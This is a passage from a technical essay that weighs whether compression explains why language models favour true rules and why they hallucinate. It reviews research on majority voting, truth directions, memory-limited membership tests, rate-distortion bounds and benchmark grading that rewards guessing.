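The scoring artifact also suggests a rival explanation. In the example with five wrong answers, a model that matches frequencies gives the right answer only 50% probability, but it is right every time if it always outputs its most probable answer. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a majority vote among the people who wrote the training text. The paper proves that a model that reproduces the average of its sources can't outperform the best of them, but sometimes can if it picks its most likely answer instead.

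Zhang and colleagues trained one 50-million-parameter model on chess games between players rated at most 1,000, and another on games between players rated at most 1,300. Both models played at a rating of about 1,500 when they nearly always chose the move to which they gave the highest probability. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in the games.

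In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues found the same with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

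Taking the majority answer doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, a 2026 paper, describes the same limit in databases of published measurements. Values from other papers outweigh a single misprint, but if most papers misread a unit in the same way, statistics alone can't identify the correct value.

Voting and compression therefore both predict that a model's top answer will be right more often when errors are scattered. In Krestnikov's experiments, 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors factored 70.4% of expressions correctly, compared with 38.3% for those trained on consistent errors. The two accounts differ about the share of probability, which should stay at 50% under voting. That share stayed flat in the experiments with several false rules and with longer false rules, which fits voting better. Voting alone does not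 explain the 59.0% result, and compression is one possible explanation.

### Types of author and truth directions

Models may also use clues about who is writing. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style, and that models learn to recognize them as a type. They trained Alpaca, a small chatbot, on truthful answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Ordinary question-and-answer training did not raise the rate. Some of the gain may come from shallow patterns, such as answering "no", which is often right for such questions.

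Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations by invented authors who interpreted symbols correctly or incorrectly. The models could extend an author's truthfulness to symbols that author had not used in training, but they did so reliably only when some authors interpreted every symbol correctly. On this account, a model can learn to avoid a consistent falsehood if it comes from a recognizable type of author. Krestnikov's problems had no named authors, so the models had no such clue.

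*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on style. If false statements tend to occur together, a model can predict the next statement better by tracking whether the previous one was true. In the paper's simplest case, each text contains two statements that are either both true or both random. Distinguishing the two kinds of text reduces the model's loss on the second statement by 1 bit if half the texts are true, and by 0.08 bits if 99% are. This explanation relies only on the log-loss, not on the length of the rules behind the statements.

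In one experiment, a one-layer Transformer memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, it developed a truth direction, a direction in its internal representations that separates true statements from false ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled as certainly false appeared together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, and the article may be correct that they didn't happen.

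Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark earlier found truth directions in large models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether these directions reflect only wording. A direction learned from comparisons of numbers identified correct Spanish translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 49%. But a direction learned from "larger than" statements was right about "smaller than" statements only 7% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one.

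*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that directions from early layers reverse on sentences containing "not", but directions from middle layers don't. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), some directions work across many subjects and others only in one. Directions learned from other kinds of falsehood often fail when a model tells users what they want to hear, and post-training makes the model represent this kind of lying less like the others. Post-training may also account for part of a chatbot's preference for the truth, since it reduces some common misconceptions that base models repeat (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

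## Does compression explain hallucination?

A language model hallucinates when it outputs a plausible falsehood as if it were a fact. The falsehood need not come from the training text, since a model trained only on true sentences can still give the wrong birthday for someone. Hallucination is therefore a different question from whether models favor true rules over false ones.

The best-known explanation of hallucination in terms of compression is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. It opens with a 2013 case in which workers at a German construction company photocopied a floor plan. The rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. The copier scanned each page into a lossy format that saves space by storing similar-looking patches only once, so it stored one label and printed it three times.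 The printed labels were sharp, so the print quality gave no sign that two of them were wrong.

Chiang argues that ChatGPT's hallucinations are compression artifacts of this kind. If a program reconstructs text after discarding 99% of the original, we should expect it to make up much of what it produces. The gaps don't show, because the model fills them with grammatical sentences.

Chiang also said the analogy would no longer apply if models began to write text as good as their training text, which developers could then use to train new models. Developers have since done this, for example by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to reason using answers that another model had written. But a model can write useful solutions to mathematical problems and still invent birthdays, so passing this test is little evidence about hallucination.

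Cho, who defends the comparison with JPEG, distinguishes two ways a model can depart from the original distribution of text. It can lose something that was probable, or it can give probability to something that was not. The second includes both hallucination and generalization. Few web pages contain the sum 245 + 821, so a model that completes it with 1,066 is probably producing something it has never seen, as is a model that invents a birthday. Lossy compression allows for both, and we can't use it to predict which of the new sentences will be true.

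The compression account also doesn't predict what form the errors will take. A model short of memory could answer "I don't know", spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates, or settle on one wrong date. Guo and Li (2026) raise this objection to earlier compression accounts in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They argue that forgetting is the natural result of limited memory, and ask why models so often invent things instead.

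### The price of rejecting a false claim

Guo and Li treat factual knowledge as a membership test. There is a huge universe of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a name with a date, and a small random set of them is true. The model is trained on all the true claims, then gives any claim a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the claim belongs to the set. Everything outside the set counts as false, so a model with unlimited memory would make no mistakes.

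In the simplest case, the model only accepts or rejects claims, and it must accept every fact. We can build such a model from a long numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts 1% of all claims. To store $n$ facts, we search the list for a rule that accepts all of them and record its number. A given rule succeeds with probability $0.01^n$, so we expect to search about $100^n$ rules, and the number takes about $n \log_2 100$ bits, or 6.6 bits per fact. The rule we find also accepts 1% of the false claims. Reducing this rate to 0.1% requires 10 bits per fact, and in general a rate of $\varepsilon$ requires $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact.

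The general theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_s P(s) \log_2 \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}.$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of the model's scores for facts, and $Q$ the distribution of its scores for false claims. Guo and Li prove that, when facts are rare among plausible claims, the minimum memory per fact is the smallest KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ that the permitted error allows. If facts and false claims received the same scores, the divergence would be 0, and the model would need no memory but would be useless for telling them apart. In the simplest case, the model accepts every fact and 1% of false claims, which gives $\log_2(1/0.01) \approx 6.6$ bits again.

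Birthdays show why a model with limited memory might invent an answer instead of giving none. Storing a date takes $\log_2 365 = 8.5$ bits. A memory can use only that much per person if it doesn't record whose birthdays it holds, but it then returns the right date for everyone it has stored and an arbitrary date for everyone else. For a stranger, it accepts one of the 365 possible claims, and the theorem gives the same figure, 8.5 bits, for that false-acceptance rate. To answer "I don't know" for 99% of strangers, the memory needs another 6.6 bits for each person it has stored, more than three quarters of what the birthday itself takes.

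### Why invented claims can look like facts

Guo and Li's main result concerns graded confidence. Suppose the model pays a log-loss of $-\log x$ when it gives a true claim the score $x$, and $-\log(1-x)$ when it gives a false claim that score. With limited memory, there is a single best arrangement. All facts get the same score $x^*$. Most false claims get 0, but a share $q$ of them also get $x^*$, where

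$$\text{memory per fact} = \log_2 \frac{1}{q}.$$

If some false claims had a score above 0 that no fact received, the model could lower their score to 0 and reduce its loss without using more memory, because the KL divergence depends only on the scores that facts receive. Every false claim with a score above 0 must therefore share that score with some of the facts. Guo and Li prove that, under log-loss, it is also best to give all the facts the same score, so no confidence threshold can remove the hallucinations without also removing the facts.

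Whether that shared score is *high* depends on the questions. If a share $\pi$ of the claims that the model has to judge are true, its loss is lowest when

$$x^* = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,q}.$$

Limited memory makes some false claims indistinguishable from facts, and the model is confident in them only if true claims are common enough. If it accepts 1% of false claims, its confidence score for the claims it accepts is 99% when half of all claims are true, but only 9% when one in 1,000 is.

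The result also depends on log-loss, which heavily penalizes a model for rejecting a fact outright. If the model only has to accept or reject each claim, it can accept fewer false claims by rejecting more facts, or the reverse. The following figures come from the theorem, with memory fixed at 6.6 bits per fact.

| Facts rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.42% |
| 50% | 0.0025% |

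The model could reduce its false acceptances by a factor of 400 if it forgot half of the facts. Hallucination is the most efficient use of memory only if forgetting is penalized heavily enough.

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small Transformers to recognize 15,145 random 15-letter strings as facts, mixing them with an equal number of new false strings at every step. The networks scored most false strings near 0 but gave some the same high scores as the facts. Their scores corresponded to about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the losses they reached. When Guo and Li gave facts more weight in the loss, the networks missed fewer facts but accepted many more false strings. In a version where 0.3% of the possible strings were facts, the minimum was 1.61 bits per fact. The theory predicts that, with that much memory, a third of the false strings would get the same score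 as the facts.

They also trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay unchanged, to make Qwen3.5-2B recognize either 10,000 random numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. In all 12 runs, the result was 14% to 22% above the minimum. The model's earlier training made it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

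These experiments fit the theorem well, but they tested models that judge claims and were trained on data with labelled falsehoods. A base model's training data has no such labels, and a chatbot usually has to produce an answer itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. The three different dates suggest that the model had spread its probability across many dates rather than concentrating it on one false date. The reader sees a date without its probability, so a random guess looks as confident as a date the model learned in training.

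In an experiment closer to ordinary use, which Guo and Li cite, Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented biographies. When a person appeared only four times in the training text, a model with about 253 million parameters answered correctly about 40% of the time, and one with 7.2 million got almost everything wrong. For people who rarely appeared in the training text, the models wrote grammatical profiles with false details.

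### Facts seen but stored too coarsely

A model can get a fact wrong because it never saw the fact or because it stored the fact badly. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate the two in a single bound. There are $N$ questions, each with one of $K$ possible answers chosen at random. The model sees the answers to $M$ of them, a share $s = M/N$, and stores what it has learned in $B$ bits. Its error rate over all the questions is then at least

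$$s\,\delta^*(B/M) \;+\; (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The second term covers questions whose answers the model never saw, where it can only guess. In the first term, $\delta^*(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate when the model has $r$ bits for each answer. Rate-distortion theory supplies it: an error rate of $D$ requires

$$r = \log_2 K - h(D) - D \log_2 (K-1)$$

bits per answer, where $h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits and random guessing takes none. Wang and colleagues work out the case of 5,000 questions and a memory of 160 bits.

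| Answers seen | Bits per answer | Error on seen questions | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

Training the model on more facts makes it less reliable about each one but slightly more accurate overall. A model that stored 48 answers perfectly and guessed the rest would have an error rate of 89.1%. If only correct answers count, storing all the facts unreliably scores better than storing a few reliably.

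The bound generously assumes that identifying which questions the model has seen takes no memory. Recording which 500 of the 5,000 questions these are would take about 2,340 bits, nearly 15 times the memory set aside for the answers. Guo and Li's theorem concerns the memory needed for this record, so the two theories describe different parts of the same problem.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by teaching Qwen3-8B made-up facts that linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They varied the number of facts and the rank of the adapter, which determines how many weights it has. The table gives the error rate on facts that the model had seen. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

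| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rose with the number of facts, and larger adapters delayed the rise. Shared structure also reduced errors, from 44.7% when the answers to 8,192 questions were all independent to 9.1% when they followed from only 820 independent facts. After learning 8,192 facts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 33.4% wrong when asked directly and 57.1% wrong when the question was paraphrased.

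But a fixed memory limit doesn't explain why the error rate rises so steeply. By the rate-distortion formula, the rank-4 adapter needed to hold at least 4,960 bits to reach an error rate of 11.8% on 2,048 facts. The same number of bits would allow an error rate of about 54% on 8,192 facts, but the actual rate was 70.4%. The additional facts may have interfered with one another, or training may have been too short. Wang and colleagues trained the model on each fact only 20 times, using two sentences per fact and ten passes through the data. A larger adapter might also learn faster, so the effect of rank doesn't show whether memory was the limit. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a rough proxy for memory and don't claim that the models follow the ideal curve.

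### How much can a model store?

If hallucinations come from a shortage of memory, we need to know how much a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this by compression in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 704 bits. If a trained model encodes such a sequence in 200 bits, it must have stored the other 504 or so. As the researchers added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so models can't use most of the extra bits for storage.

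Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and counted only the knowledge that a model could use to answer questions. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

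The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of Transformers that memorized random labels. Guo and Li's adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable weight.

At 2 bits per parameter, the middle of this range, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. That is enough for 900 million people's birthdays, including the 6.6 bits per person for rejecting strangers. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 600 billion parameters, so it is very unlikely to have lacked room for the 15 bits Kalai's birthday needs. A more likely reason for its error is that the date appears rarely in its training text.

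Guo and Li reply that the memory available for random facts is much smaller than a model's total capacity. Training favors patterns such as grammar because they reduce the loss on many more tokens, and regularization (methods such as weight decay that discourage memorizing) limits the memory left for random facts. This is plausible, but in their experiments they infer the amount of memory from the model's scores. Without an independent estimate for ordinary models, any hallucination could count as evidence of too little memory.

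There is broader evidence that a model's size limits its factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li asked models 1,400 questions of varying obscurity, such as when a little-known museum was founded. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. We would expect this difference if reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters and arbitrary facts cannot.

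The correlation is somewhat inflated because Li removed questions that a stronger reference model had answered wrongly but a weaker one had answered correctly. This filter doesn't obviously explain the more informative result, the lack of improvement over time. However, the study measures models' factual knowledge, and a model that lacks a fact could still answer "I don't know."

### Guessing without a memory limit

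Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination without assuming any limit on memory. They start from a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid, and use the language model as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta.$$

The error rate is how often the model generates a false statement, and the misclassification rate is measured on a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid statements and possible errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates statements above the probability threshold and how often such statements occur in real text.

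For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how often a new text will mention a fact the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the text will mention such facts equally often and have to guess them. With a billion training examples, the theorem's correction terms, apart from miscalibration, come to about one percentage point.

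Training on log-loss tends to keep miscalibration low, because if a model generated statements above the threshold too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a constant and rescaling would lower its loss. A model could avoid every error by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would imitate the training text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

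"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination in chatbots to grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. The paper proposes stating a confidence target in the question. With a 90% target, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, so the same guess would score −7 on average, while an answer with 95% confidence would still score 0.5.

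Some mistakes don't come from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. Kalai and colleagues call this a "poor model" error, because the answer is in the question and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets it right by spelling out the word. Neither Guo and Li's theorem nor Wang and colleagues' bound applies to this error.

Interpretability research suggests that models often have the information they need to abstain. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into separate features, and found features that indicate whether the model recognizes a person, film or other entity. By changing these features, the researchers made a chatbot refuse questions about entities it knew or invent details about ones it didn't. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so post-training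 seems to have adapted an existing signal for use in refusals.

This complicates the explanation from limited memory. A base model may have a signal that a name is unfamiliar and still generate a biography, because biographies usually follow names in its training text. But the signal is a membership test, so Guo and Li's result applies to it, and with limited memory some unfamiliar names will register as familiar. We could check this by measuring how often the feature responds to invented names. If limited memory causes these errors, they should be more common in models that store facts about more people per parameter.

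### More facts, retrieval and abstention

The three theories make different predictions about three changes that developers can make.

| Change | Guo and Li | Wang and colleagues | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| More facts, same memory | More false claims accepted | More errors on seen facts, but not necessarily overall | Fewer errors if fewer facts remain unseen |
| Retrieval | Helps by removing the memory limit | Helps, but the model must find and use the right fact | Helps, but guessing still pays when the search fails |
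| Training to abstain | Fewer false claims accepted, more facts rejected | Fewer questions answered, more of them correctly | Large gains if grading stops rewarding guesses |

Adding facts should be the clearest test between the theories. In Guo and Li's theory, a one-million-bit memory holding 100,000 facts has 10 bits per fact and accepts 0.1% of false claims as true. With 200,000 facts, it has 5 bits per fact and accepts 3.1%. In Kalai and colleagues' theory, adding the same facts should reduce hallucination if they leave fewer gaps. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, errors increased on facts the model had already seen. A theory about unseen facts doesn't predict this increase, although short training may be partly responsible for it.

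Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, is less useful for deciding between them, because all three predict that it helps. But it doesn't remove every limit. When Wang and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, models made more errors as the number of facts grew, at least for facts in the middle of the prompt and questions that used different wording. They present this only as an analogy to limited memory.

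Guo and Li argue that filtering a model's answers can only exchange hallucinations for refusals, while Kalai and colleagues expect better grading to help considerably. Both can be right, because a few more refusals can prevent many hallucinations. In the example with 6.6 bits per fact, a model that gives up 10% of its facts more than halves its false acceptances. If current benchmarks push models towards answering everything, developers can reduce hallucinations without adding memory. But Li notes that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in heavily safety-tuned models, though such models may refuse for reasons other than doubt.

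### Do log-loss and finite memory already imply this?

A critic could say that calling the model a compressor adds nothing, because these theories assume only that training minimizes log-loss and that memory is finite. Kalai and colleagues' theorem doesn't even assume finite memory. But the two assumptions don't determine what kind of errors a model makes, as three ways of storing birthdays show.

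Suppose a model has 4.26 bits of memory per person for storing birthdays, half of the 8.5 it needs. It could store the exact date for half of the people and nothing for the rest, or narrow everyone's birthday to about 19 possible dates. It could also use the code from Wang and colleagues' bound, which gives one definite date for each person but gets some of them wrong, with no sign of which.

| What the model stores | Average log-loss | Best guess correct | Can it tell which answers to trust? |
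|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dates for half the people | 4.26 bits | 50% | Yes |
| About 19 possible dates for everyone | 4.26 bits | 5% | No, all are equally doubtful |
| One date for everyone, some wrong | 4.26 bits | 61% | No |

All three options have the same log-loss on the birthdays and use the same amount of memory for dates, though the first also needs about 1 bit per person to record whose dates it holds. Only the third behaves like Chiang's photocopier. The third option is best if only correct answers count, while the first is best if wrong answers carry a heavy penalty.

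Rate-distortion theory adds something to "the model minimizes next-token loss", because it gives the 61% figure and the storage needed to reject unfamiliar claims. But it doesn't determine which kind of storage training produces. Guo and Li obtain a single answer only by adding labelled false claims to the training, and Wang and colleagues only by counting just the correct answers. To pass the equal-loss test, someone who blames hallucination on compression would have to predict which information a network will lose. Wang and colleagues' experiment could be extended to check such a prediction. They report how often the model was wrong about facts it had seen. The probabilities it gave to those wrong answers would help show whether it had stored a false digit or was guessing.
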